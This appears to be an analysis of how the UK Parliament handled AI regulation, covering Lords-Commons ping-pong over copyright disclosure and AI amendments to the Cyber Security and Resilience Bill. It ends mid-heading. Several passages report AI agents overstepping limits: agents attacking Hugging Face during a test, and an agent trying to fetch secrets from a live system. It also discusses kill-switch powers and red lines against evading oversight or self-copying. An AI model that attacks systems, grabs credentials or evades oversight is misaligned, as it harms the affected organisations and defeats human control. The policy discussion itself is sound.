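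Some of De Zoete and Burnikell's evidence came from the developers. The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised the figures. Anthropic's models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had already published that figure in September. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, compared with about half a day at the start of the year. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. AISI is good at testing what a model can do, but it depends on the companies to tell it how they use their models internally, and so Parliament depends on them too.

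The session's main news was about a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had taken some benefit and pension services offline the previous week. Burnham first said that the attack's "speed and nature" indicated the use of AI tools, and then said, "We are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" (LBC, *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*). The government had not named the tools or methods involved, and its assessment was not a finished forensic finding (IBTimes UK, *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*). Nobody had publicly identified the attackers either.

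He told the chairs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not break the figure down, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Without the totals, the rise could be from a handful of reports to a few more, or from hundreds to thousands. A written question asking for the monthly numbers would be a simple way to find out.

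Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet" and said he was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

He then set out four principles for an international agreement:

- People should keep control of AI, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
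- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" at its Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and 10 Downing Street said it would offer other countries its expertise. Inc. Russia reported that AISI was planning voluntary industry standards on how developers monitor their most advanced models, how open they are about automating research, and how they manage risk.

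The new Cabinet committee on AI may help ministers to coordinate, but it gives Parliament little information. Cabinet committees normally keep their discussions confidential, so MPs will know who is in charge but not what advice the ministers received or who disagreed. Similarly, Downing Street disclosed that Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing and asked what they were seeing in their own research, but not what they told him.

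Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires the organisations covered to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government would also add a commitment to review whether the rules should cover its own services. None of this would govern how developers test models or when they withhold them. Neither Downing Street's account of the session nor the reports by Self and LBC mention a bill that would.

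Burnham had only asked developers for transparency. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, thought Britain should consider making it a condition of operating in the country, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed the prime minister's call for international cooperation in a statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *'We're at the tipping point'*. But Amodei had gone further than Burnham on whether to legislate. IBTimes UK noted that he had published an essay that month proposing principles for AI legislation, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators.

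The AISI letter also weakens the answer that peers received in July, when the minister said that the government would act if it needed to and that AISI would advise it. De Zoete and Burnikell now warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". A government that waits for such evidence would have to draft a bill and get it through both houses while the acceleration continued. Ministers could reasonably say that AISI is very uncertain, and that a detailed law written now might target the wrong risks. That argument is much stronger against strict limits on training than against a duty to report incidents, which would help ministers find out what is happening.

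## Can an upper chamber force through what the lower house has rejected?

The House of Lords cannot make law without the House of Commons, so it cannot force through a clause that the government's majority keeps rejecting. But it can hold up the rest of the bill until ministers offer a concession. Peers tried this in 2025 with the Data (Use and Access) Bill, because they wanted AI developers to disclose the copyright works they used in training. They defeated the government five times between January and June but won only a report with a deadline, not the disclosure duty. By the time the report came out in March 2026, ministers had dropped the copyright policy that started the dispute.

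### How two houses agree on one text

Both houses must pass a bill in the same words before it can become law. If the second house amends the bill, it returns to the first, and the two houses begin exchanging it in a process called ping-pong. No rule limits how long this can last. A house that receives a disputed amendment can accept it, reject it with a reason, or propose an alternative, called an amendment in lieu.

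If peers insist on an amendment that MPs have rejected, and MPs then insist on their rejection and offer nothing in lieu, the houses have reached double insistence and the bill falls. An offer in lieu, even a small one, prevents this.

The Commons has claimed control of taxes and public spending, known as financial privilege, since the seventeenth century. When a Lords amendment would cost public money, the Speaker or a deputy tells MPs that it engages this privilege. MPs can accept the amendment, and the Commons then records that it has waived its privilege. If they reject it, they give privilege as their only reason. By convention, peers then drop the amendment, though they can propose a different one.

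The deputy speaker told an MP on 22 May 2025 that invoking financial privilege was a matter for the Chair, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). The MP had suggested, as people often do, that ministers invoke it. But ministers have the votes to decide whether the House waives the privilege.

The Salisbury convention protects bills that the governing party promised in its manifesto. It dates from 1945, when Labour had a huge majority in the Commons and very few peers. Viscount Cranborne, later Marquess of Salisbury, led the Conservatives in the Lords and accepted that they should not vote down such bills at second reading, the debate on a bill's general principle. Peers now also avoid "wrecking" amendments that would defeat the purpose of a manifesto bill, but they can still make other changes.

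If peers still refuse to pass a bill, the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 allow it to become law without them. The Commons must pass the same bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its second reading there in the first session and its final passage there in the second. Governments seldom go this far, and the last law made this way was the Hunting Act 2004. (Japan's lower house can override its upper house much faster, but needs a two-thirds majority.)

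The Parliament Acts apply only to a bill that MPs have passed and "sent up to the House of Lords", which excludes any bill that starts there. The government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the Lords in October 2024. If peers had let it fall, ministers would have had to introduce a new version in the Commons and wait two sessions.

Some peers thought this gave them a stronger position. Chris Bryant, the minister handling the bill in the Commons, told MPs that double insistence "would kill the Bill wherever the Bill had started", according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*. He was right, but a bill that starts in the Commons, as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did, is easier to revive. MPs can pass it again in the next session, and peers then cannot delay it any further.

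### Five defeats

Baroness Kidron, a film director and Crossbencher, led the campaign for disclosure. She argued that owners could not enforce copyright law without knowing whose work the developers had taken, and she did not want to change the law itself. The table lists her side's votes first for the Lords and the government's votes first for the Commons.

| Lords vote in 2025 | Margin | What peers wanted | Commons response |
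|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January: 145 to 126 | 19 | Developers must obey UK copyright law and disclose the works they use | Government removed it in committee in March |
| 12 May: 272 to 125 | 147 | Disclosure regulations within a year of the act, with enforcement | 14 May: rejected by 297 to 168, citing financial privilege |
| 19 May: 287 to 118 | 169 | Disclosure regulations within six months of a government report, with enforcement optional | 22 May: rejected by 195 to 124, citing financial privilege |
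| 2 June: 242 to 116 | 126 | A ministerial statement and a draft bill within three months of the report | 3 June: rejected by 317 to 185 as unnecessary and inappropriate |
| 4 June: 221 to 116 | 105 | The same statement and draft bill | 10 June: rejected by 303 to 189, with small concessions in lieu |

The January vote came before ping-pong, while the Lords was first examining the bill. Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues* reports that ministers removed the clauses during the Commons committee stage. MPs later voted down a Liberal Democrat attempt to restore them.

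Kidron then narrowed her demand to transparency. According to Complete Music Update's *House Of Lords puts transparency obligation for AI companies back into Data* (2025), this won over the Conservative front bench in the Lords, which had abstained on her earlier amendments. Their support probably explains most of the increase from 145 votes to 272. Since no party has a majority in the Lords, the official opposition can often decide whether the government loses narrowly or heavily.

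The May amendment would have required developers with significant numbers of British users to give copyright owners a way to identify every one of their works used in a model, according to UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments*. Developers would also have had to name the bots that collect data for them and state each bot's purpose. The bill's existing rules on investigations and fines would have applied.

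Enforcing the amendment would have cost public money, so MPs could reject it without discussing whether disclosure was a good idea. Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) records the vote as 297 to 168. Kidron's next version therefore said only that the regulations "may" provide for enforcement. It also dropped the clause on bots and put off the deadline until after the government had reported on copyright and AI.

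On 22 May the Chair ruled that this version also engaged financial privilege. The MP who had questioned the use of privilege could not see how, since "may" did not oblige the government to spend anything. In the same debate Kyle, as technology secretary, complained that the amendment did "not include powers of enforcement". If peers included enforcement, the Commons could reject the amendment because of the cost, and if they made enforcement optional, ministers could call the amendment too weak.

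The June amendment would have required ministers to state their view on the extent of copyright infringement and to publish a draft bill requiring transparency. It put no duty on developers. Nobody claimed that it engaged financial privilege, so the Commons had to give a substantive reason for rejecting it. The Commons said that the statement was unnecessary because the government was already going to publish a report and an economic assessment, and that demanding a draft bill within three months of those was not appropriate. Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) gives the vote as 317 to 185.

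Financial privilege therefore both delayed Kidron and weakened her demand, which shrank over three weeks from a legal duty on AI developers to a duty on ministers to publish a draft. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer who had backed her throughout, said that everyone knew the June amendment was inadequate, and Kidron herself said there were better amendments. In the same debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason*, the Conservative Lord Parkinson accused the government of wasting two rounds by hiding behind process.

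### Why ministers could wait

The government was never close to losing in the Commons. Its narrowest win was by 71 votes on 22 May, when more than 300 MPs did not vote, according to Beyond the Vote (2025). In that debate, several Labour backbenchers urged Kyle to take reserve powers over transparency in case voluntary arrangements failed. But Parallel Parliament (2025) lists no Labour MP among the opponents in its party breakdown of the 10 June vote. The Lords gave backbenchers several chances to complain, but ministers could tolerate complaints as long as nobody rebelled.

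The government also limited each Commons debate to an hour, and on 22 May Kyle spoke for 33 minutes of it. Peers had no such limit. The government's chief whip told them that by 11 June they had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on the last four rounds of ping-pong (Parallel Parliament, *Commons Amendments*, 2025).

On 4 June peers insisted on an amendment for the first time. The minister in the Lords, Baroness Jones, accused them of being willing to collapse a bill that would help bereaved parents, create offences for intimate deepfakes and grow the economy by £10 billion. Kidron replied that only the Commons could now make the bill fail. MPs could accept her amendment, propose an alternative, or insist on their rejection and let the bill fall.

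She then gave away most of her bargaining power by promising, before the vote, to accept the Commons' decision and not press the case again. She had good reasons, since the measures for bereaved parents came from one of her own earlier campaigns and the promise may have reassured peers nervous about defying the Commons. But ministers now knew they had to get through only one more round.

Ministers offered the same concessions they had tabled in the Lords on 4 June, which peers had passed over in favour of Kidron's amendment. MPs approved them on 10 June by 303 to 189 (TheyWorkForYou, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2025). Because the concessions formally counted as amendments in lieu, the houses avoided double insistence. Kidron called it a "pretence" that they were amendments in lieu in any meaningful sense, but the procedure did not require them to be new or generous.

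The Conservative front bench also set a limit on 2 June, when Viscount Camrose said that a responsible opposition could not engage in "protracted ping-pong" and must ultimately respect the elected house, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The rebels had 45 fewer votes that day than on 19 May, and their vote fell by another 21 two days later, although BBC's *Government AI copyright plan suffers fourth House of Lords defeat* suggested that their support was, if anything, growing.

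Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, made a last attempt on 11 June. He proposed putting the disclosure duty directly into copyright law and exempting works that a developer had licensed. Owners would enforce the duty by suing, so the government would not need to pay a regulator, which would have avoided the problem with financial privilege. But Kidron had already promised to stop. Westminster Brief records that Berkeley withdrew his proposal without a vote, saying that "enough probably is enough". The two houses had agreed the bill, and it became law on 19 June.

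The power to veto a bill gives a house little leverage if everyone knows it wants the bill to pass. Peers liked most of this bill. They might have bargained harder over one they disliked, especially if the Parliament Acts did not cover it.

### What the peers obtained

Before ping-pong began, ministers had promised to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI within twelve months of the bill becoming law. A month of resistance got the government to cut the deadline to nine months and add two subjects to the report, how to enforce the rules and what to do about AI systems developed abroad. Ministers also had to tell Parliament after six months how the work was going, unless they had already finished it.

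Outside the bill, Kyle also announced working groups of technologists and creative businesses, and Bryant offered to set up a group of interested MPs and peers. Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chaired the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, called Bryant's group a "distraction technique". She said the previous government's talks between the two industries had collapsed because the status quo suited developers who were acting in bad faith.

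Jones also told peers on 11 June that the government was considering a broader AI law to deliver its manifesto commitment, and that she expected any such law to deal with the creative sector. The King's Speech eleven months later contained no AI bill. Peers could hold ministers to the nine-month deadline because it was in the act, but they had no similar way to enforce an assurance given in debate.

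The progress statement came on 15 December 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Opt out cop out* (2026). The report and the assessment followed on 18 March 2026, the last day the act allowed. The consultation that informed them received 11,520 responses, according to Wilkins's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (2026).

The government had assessed four options, which DLA Piper (2026) sets out:

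- leave the law as it was;
- require a licence whenever anyone used copyright works;
- let developers mine copyright works for data without asking, and give owners no way to refuse;
- let developers do this unless owners opted out, with supporting rules on transparency.

Ministers had preferred the opt-out when they launched the consultation in December 2024. They now said they preferred none of the four options, because the evidence was thin and other countries were taking different approaches. There was no longer any proposal for a copyright exception for AI training.

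In *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), the lawyer Oliver Fairhurst describes the government's report as part of the compromise between the houses. He thought the government had "essentially binned all of its options" while it waited for court cases, the economy and foreign regulation to develop. According to Osborne Clarke, ministers planned to gather more evidence on transparency, licensing and enforcement, and to consult in the summer on digital replicas of people. According to Compare the Cloud's *UK Government Unveils Copyright and AI Report in Major Policy Reset* (2026), they would not change copyright law until they were confident that a reform would meet their aims for the economy and the public.

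Neither the government's preferred policy nor the peers' alternative became law, so developers still had no duty to tell British copyright owners what they had used. Keeping the old law helps those owners somewhat, because an opt-out would have left them to police every developer's use of their work. It helps less when the training happens abroad. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court decided in November 2025, the picture agency Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

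It is hard to say how much credit the Lords deserves for the end of the opt-out. Kyle told MPs on 22 May, three days after the third defeat, that he had once believed opting out could bring the two sides together and now accepted that it could not. He also regretted stating a preference before everyone felt heard. The timing is consistent with peers having changed his mind. But Sir Elton John and other musicians were attacking him in the press that week, and thousands of people had already answered the consultation. He might have retreated even if the Lords had not voted, though perhaps later and more quietly.

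The link to the published documents is stronger. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) attributes them directly to the compromise between the houses. Without a legal deadline, ministers could have left the consultation unanswered for much longer.

### Should an unelected house do this?

Bryant argued against the peers that "only one house is elected." He thought they should be especially careful when the governing party held so few seats in the Lords, since they could otherwise defeat it whenever they liked. He also complained that earlier long disputes had been about what was in a bill, while this one was about something the government had left out. If peers can block a bill until ministers add an unrelated policy, they are starting to set the government's programme rather than revise it.

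This argument persuaded some of Kidron's own supporters. Lord Brennan, who had been an MP for 23 years, could not bring himself to vote to send the amendment back once the Commons had clearly rejected it. Lord Knight, another Labour peer, voted with the government on the issue for the first time on 4 June. He thought ministers had handled it appallingly, but that the elected house should now prevail. He also described the bill as a manifesto commitment. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones denied that, and said the Salisbury convention did not apply. The convention would have made little difference even if it had applied, because a disclosure duty would not have wrecked anything else in the bill.

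Kidron's side replied that they were asking the government to think again, which is what a revising chamber is for. Lord Russell of Liverpool cited House of Lords Library research showing that, since 1997, 14 bills that started in the Lords had gone through three or more rounds of ping-pong, and two had gone to five. One of the peers' supporters had told the BBC that this dispute was "uncharted territory", which overstated how unusual it was.

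Peers also had knowledge that MPs often lacked, but some had a stake in the issue. Berkeley was a composer, Clement-Jones chaired a society that collects money for authors, and Lord Freyberg belonged to one that does the same for artists. They declared these interests, and they were probably right that creators needed to know who was using their work. But a House of Lords with as many AI engineers as artists might have voted differently.

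Independence is a better argument for the Lords than expertise. Most peers do not need a minister's favour or a party's nomination to keep their seats, and Kidron thanked Labour colleagues who had "sat on their hands" or occasionally voted with her. In the Commons, Labour MPs who disliked the policy mostly criticised it only in speeches. On 11 June the Conservative Lord Forsyth warned that a government which relied on its majority to do anything it liked was on the road to what Hailsham had called "elective dictatorship".

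Labour won its majority with a third of the vote, and the parties whose MPs opposed the government on 10 June had together won well over half. That weakens the claim that the government spoke for the voters on copyright, but it does not give peers a mandate, since they are unelected.

On balance, the democratic objection to what the peers did is fairly weak. They delayed a popular bill by about a month, obtained some documents, and let the elected house have the last word. The objection would have been much stronger if they had let the bill fall, because bereaved parents and victims of deepfakes would have lost out over an argument that did not concern them.

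Lord Pannick, a Crossbencher and barrister, asked how much weight the government had given to American concerns in resisting Kidron. Jones answered a narrower question, saying there were no side deals in the trade agreement with the United States.

Peers will rarely have circumstances as favourable for a law on frontier AI safety as they had in the copyright dispute. Copyright owners knew what they stood to lose. Ministers and peers both put the number of people in the creative industries at 2.4 million, and some of the most famous were willing to insult the government on television. The Conservative front bench also supported their cause for a while. People whom a future AI system might harm do not yet know who they are, and have no trade association to write to peers for them.

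## How do amendments on frontier AI get into a government's own bill?

Labour never introduced its promised AI bill, so members who wanted rules for frontier developers had to attach them to bills on other subjects. Their main opportunity in 2026 was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of power companies, hospitals and other essential services. Ministers rejected AI amendments to it from February until early September. On 19 October they tabled their own AI clause, which peers added to the bill. The clause gives powers to ministers, whereas most of the rejected amendments would have imposed duties on companies.

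### Winning a vote or winning over a minister

Supporters of an amendment can persuade ministers to adopt the idea or defeat the government in a vote. In the Commons, a defeat would take 84 Labour MPs switching sides. Peers defeat the government much more often, but MPs can then remove their changes.

Persuasion usually starts in committee. A member tables a probing amendment, which they don't expect to pass, to make the minister explain the government's position. The minister says what is wrong with it and perhaps promises to reconsider. The member then withdraws it, because an amendment that has lost a vote is harder to bring back later. If ministers do reconsider, they return with their own version, which government lawyers have drafted and the whips support. That version will almost certainly stay in the bill, but ministers choose its wording.

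An amendment also has to fall within the bill's scope. This bill's long title, which states its purpose, limits it to systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities" (UK Parliament, 2026). A clause licensing all frontier models would probably have been out of order, so members had to describe the dangers of AI as dangers to networks. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes Baroness Kidron's list of things that no AI product should be able to do. One is to support the development of biological weapons, but only "to facilitate attacks on critical infrastructure", which is not the use that most people who worry about these weapons have in mind.

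### What MPs asked for

On 5 February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Conservative Ben Spencer proposed an AI amendment in the Commons committee on the bill. The bill lists what an organisation must consider when deciding whether to report an incident. Spencer wanted the list to include whether the incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if somebody had prevented the harm, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). All the members who proposed AI amendments in committee, including Spencer, withdrew them.

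Ministers said the bill was technology-agnostic. Its duties depend on the service an organisation provides and the damage an incident could do, not on the technology behind it. A hospital that loses its records must report the loss whether the cause was a criminal gang, a faulty update or an AI agent. This is a sensible way to write a law that has to last. Ministers can also update the requirements by regulations, as MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) notes.

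But a law of this kind suits the organisations that suffer incidents better than the companies that build AI. According to Westminster Brief, when a minister introduced the bill in the Lords, it would have newly regulated groups including data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and firms that run other organisations' IT. Existing rules already covered large online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies. A company that only trains a model and sells access to it does not clearly belong to any of these groups, although it may be the only organisation that can explain why its agent misbehaved.

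The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much stronger measure, new clause 12, which would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the proposal, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

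Eleven other MPs had sponsored the clause by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026). Seven were Labour members, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. The group was unusually broad, but it included only eight Labour MPs, counting Sobel.

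Ministers could have used the power only if three conditions held:

- something had compromised an important network;
- an AI system that a data centre "used or deployed" had caused or contributed to this;
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

They would then have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and practise for one regularly. If officials closed a site or turned off its systems themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to reverse the decision and award compensation.

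Andrea Miotti, who founded Control AI, said that the clause would also help if somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The wording gives little support to that claim, because it defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to essential services, and a model still in development is normally available to neither. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the clause might not have covered them even if they had been running in Britain. Ministers could also point to Part 4 of the bill, which lets them give directions to regulated organisations on national security grounds. Large data centres will be among those organisations, though Part 4 does not oblige them to rehearse a shutdown.

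MPs debated the clause on 16 June with a long list of others, which Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out, but they never voted on it. The Speaker allows separate votes on only a few amendments, and tends to favour those from the opposition parties' front benches. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the results of the three votes that day:

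| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology | 77 | 255 |
| A register of states that threaten British cyber security | 151 | 258 |
| Limits on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial | 162 | 246 |

None of these was about frontier AI. MPs also did not vote on amendment 6, a modest proposal to help AISI learn about incidents. It would have required the national response team that receives incident reports to send AISI the technical information within 72 hours if an incident materially involved machine learning. It would have put no new duty on any company, so it is the hardest of these proposals to refuse as a burden on business. The bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

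In July the minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to MPs about questions left over from the debate. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the food sector and internet-connected components among the letter's subjects, but not the shutdown of AI systems.

### What peers asked for

Peers first debated the bill on 14 July, when critics said it had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems two days later. When peers began to examine the bill in detail on 1 September, they could cite METR's investigation of the attack.

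Peers proposed the amendments in Grand Committee, which meets outside the main chamber of the House of Lords and does not vote. A single objection there is enough to stop an amendment. Every proposal is therefore a request to ministers, with the implied threat of a vote at the next stage, report stage, where the government has no majority.

| Proposed by | Who would have had to act | When | AISI's part |
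|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Clement-Jones | Data centres and operators of AI systems | In an emergency | None mentioned |
| Baroness Kidron | Providers of AI products that count as digital services | Before releasing a product in the UK | Test and approve it |
| Lord Tarassenko | Digital services that rely on AI | While managing their security risks | Issue guidance for them to follow |
| Baroness Harding | Organisations regulated under the bill | Within 72 hours of learning of a near miss | None for near misses |

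Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea behind Sobel's clause. He called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

Kidron's plan was the most ambitious. Another of her amendments would have added AI products to the digital services that the bill regulates. Their providers would have had to show that the products could not cross certain "red lines", which included evading human oversight, copying themselves autonomously and carrying out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. AISI would have had to approve each product before anyone in the UK could use it.

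Clement-Jones and Harding, a Conservative, both signed Kidron's red lines amendment, so she had the beginnings of a cross-party majority. But a test can show that a model is able to do something, not that it never will, so a strict reading of her clause might have kept every highly capable model off the British market. A looser reading would have left AISI to decide how much risk was acceptable, which Byrne's committee later said was a job for ministers. The clause would also have made AISI a licensing authority, putting its voluntary access to models at some risk.

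Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor and Crossbencher, made more modest proposals. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments connected with statutory powers for AISI and cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for them. The one in the 26 August list would have required digital services that relied on AI to follow AISI's guidance as well as the data protection regulator's. This would have given AISI a role in law without requiring it to judge individual models. But the duty would have applied to companies that use AI, so it would have affected developers mainly through their customers' demands.

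Harding ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015. Her amendment would have required companies to report near misses, events that could have compromised data or a service but did not. It would also have required them to report "cyber threats", which it defined as "any potential circumstance, event or action that could" harm a system or its users. That definition was so broad that a large company could find several threats to report in a single morning. A narrower one would have fixed this while keeping the requirement to report near misses.

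Ministers rejected the AI proposals in Grand Committee. Mondaq reports that some people in government did not want the bill to become an omnibus, and that ministers also opposed Lord Birt's idea of a single regulator for cyber resilience. The objection to an omnibus is less convincing because the government tabled 64 amendments of its own, so ministers were evidently willing to expand the bill on subjects they had chosen. According to the Conservative Lord Holmes, those amendments would create a parallel system for dealing with high-risk vendors.

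### The clause that ministers wrote

On 12 October the government announced that it would look at strengthening the bill against AI-related risks, and at how to identify and learn from near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It tabled its clause a week later, and peers were due to debate the clause on 26 October. By then both houses had finished examining the bill in committee.

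Published accounts of the clause differ considerably. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those who refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. The government wanted to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

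Smith and Miller may be describing different parts of the same power. Smith was mainly concerned with which companies it could cover, while Miller was describing the event that would allow the government to ask questions. The bill lets regulators designate a company as a "critical supplier" if essential services depend on it heavily enough. Smith pointed out that if an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could become a critical supplier wherever it is based.

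Together these accounts suggest that the clause binds a frontier developer only indirectly. An essential service would have to rely on the developer's model, and a regulator would have to decide that the developer was critical. A developer with no such customers in Britain would probably be outside the clause, however capable its models were. Ministers would also have to settle much of the detail in regulations, such as whether a company had to hand over records of an agent's actions or the results of its safety tests, and until they make those regulations a developer has little or nothing to comply with.

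Miller noticed two omissions. A company that had never overseen an agent could argue that it had not lost oversight of it. Companies would also still report near misses only voluntarily, if at all. At Miller's own company, HelmGuard, an AI agent had tried to fetch secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. No incident resulted, so HelmGuard would have had no duty to tell anyone. Miller has a commercial interest in persuading businesses to watch their agents, but his point seems right. Spencer's February amendment would at least have made organisations consider failures that somebody had prevented.

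It is also doubtful that the clause would have covered the Hugging Face attack itself. The agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, and neither that company nor OpenAI was clearly the kind of supplier to British essential services that the bill is meant to cover. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. He replied that he might have to write to her, Miller reported.

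Tarassenko's amendment would have applied before anything went wrong, while the government's clause, on Miller's account, applies afterwards. But the clause could apply to a developer directly, which Tarassenko's guidance would not. If Smith is right about compulsory testing, the clause goes considerably further than anything Tarassenko proposed. Byrne's committee does not seem to have read it that way. A month after ministers tabled it, the committee was still asking for a separate AI bill with a legal right of access to models.

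Smith objected that rules like these could delay model releases in Britain. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Delays are a real risk for a country that depends on foreign models, but Britain had no law on frontier models, so other rules or the companies' own plans must explain the British figure. A duty to provide information after an incident would also give developers little reason to withhold a model.

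### What changed ministers' minds

The Hugging Face attack cannot be the whole reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill, though Miller wrote that it is widely seen as the reason. Ministers were still refusing AI amendments in early September, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Between then and October, the report stage drew closer, and with it the first votes that ministers could lose. A hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had also signed an open letter warning that AI-driven attacks would spread within months, according to Mondaq. Their warning made it easier for ministers to act without seeming hostile to the industry.

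Pressure from peers seems to have influenced the rules on sharing information abroad. In June MPs voted down Sir Iain Duncan Smith's amendment on countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. Four peers, from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Crossbenches, then tabled almost the same text in the Lords. According to Telecompaper, the government promised in October to restrict sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This may be stricter than Duncan Smith's amendment, which allowed sharing unless a minister ruled a country out, because the government's version starts with a short list of permitted partners. The restriction had little to do with AI agents, so the summer's incidents do not explain it.

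A lost vote can therefore be useful if another house takes up the same idea a few months later. Ministers may have had their own reasons for changing the sharing rules, so the evidence is only suggestive. But it fits a familiar pattern in which governments refuse an amendment in the Commons and concede it in the Lords.

By late November the bill had completed every stage in both houses except the last, in which the houses settle their differences over amendments. On 30 November IBTimes UK still described it as a bill the government planned to pass. Once the houses agree on the text, the bill will need only royal assent. Ministers will then have to consult on the AI regulations and write them.

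### A duty becomes a power

The Crime and Policing Bill shows more clearly what can be exchanged in a concession, because in March 2026 peers accepted both a duty and the government's alternative to it. Kidron proposed making it a crime to supply an AI chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it. The offence would also have covered suppliers who failed to assess this risk or failed to reduce it. She cited a Center for Countering Digital Hate test in which eight out of ten chatbots would help somebody plan a shooting. Peers backed her proposal by 203 to 148 (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism*).

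Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the offence would criminalise people who neither intended nor knew about the harm. He also said it would apply only to companies based in the UK. That was a serious weakness, since the chatbots Kidron named included ChatGPT and Gemini, which US companies make.

The government's amendment instead gave the technology secretary the power to change the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulations, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers would consult first, and both houses would have to approve the regulations. Hanson said the power was deliberately broad because there was "no stable technological line" between one kind of chatbot and another. The power could also reach further than Kidron's offence, because the Online Safety Act already applies to foreign services with enough British users.

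Kidron replied that the amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". Her offence would have specified what suppliers must not do, while the government's amendment set no rules for them yet, and a later minister could use its powers strictly, weakly or not at all. She also thought it inappropriate for one person in one department to be able to rewrite an act that Parliament had spent years debating. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power.

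After the vote, ministers had the votes in the Commons to remove the offence, which they opposed, and to keep the power, which they had written themselves. This kind of exchange also weakens the rebels' case in the next round, because a minister can tell MPs that the government has already acted. That gives a member who is uneasy about chatbots but wants to support the government a respectable reason to do so.

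Ministers sometimes leave such powers unused, as the Treasury did for more than two years with its power over critical suppliers to the financial system. Even a duty may have no effect until ministers bring it into force. Parliament voted in 2017 to make pornography sites check their users' ages, but ministers repeatedly delayed bringing the duty into force and gave it up in October 2019.

### Regulations that members can only accept or reject

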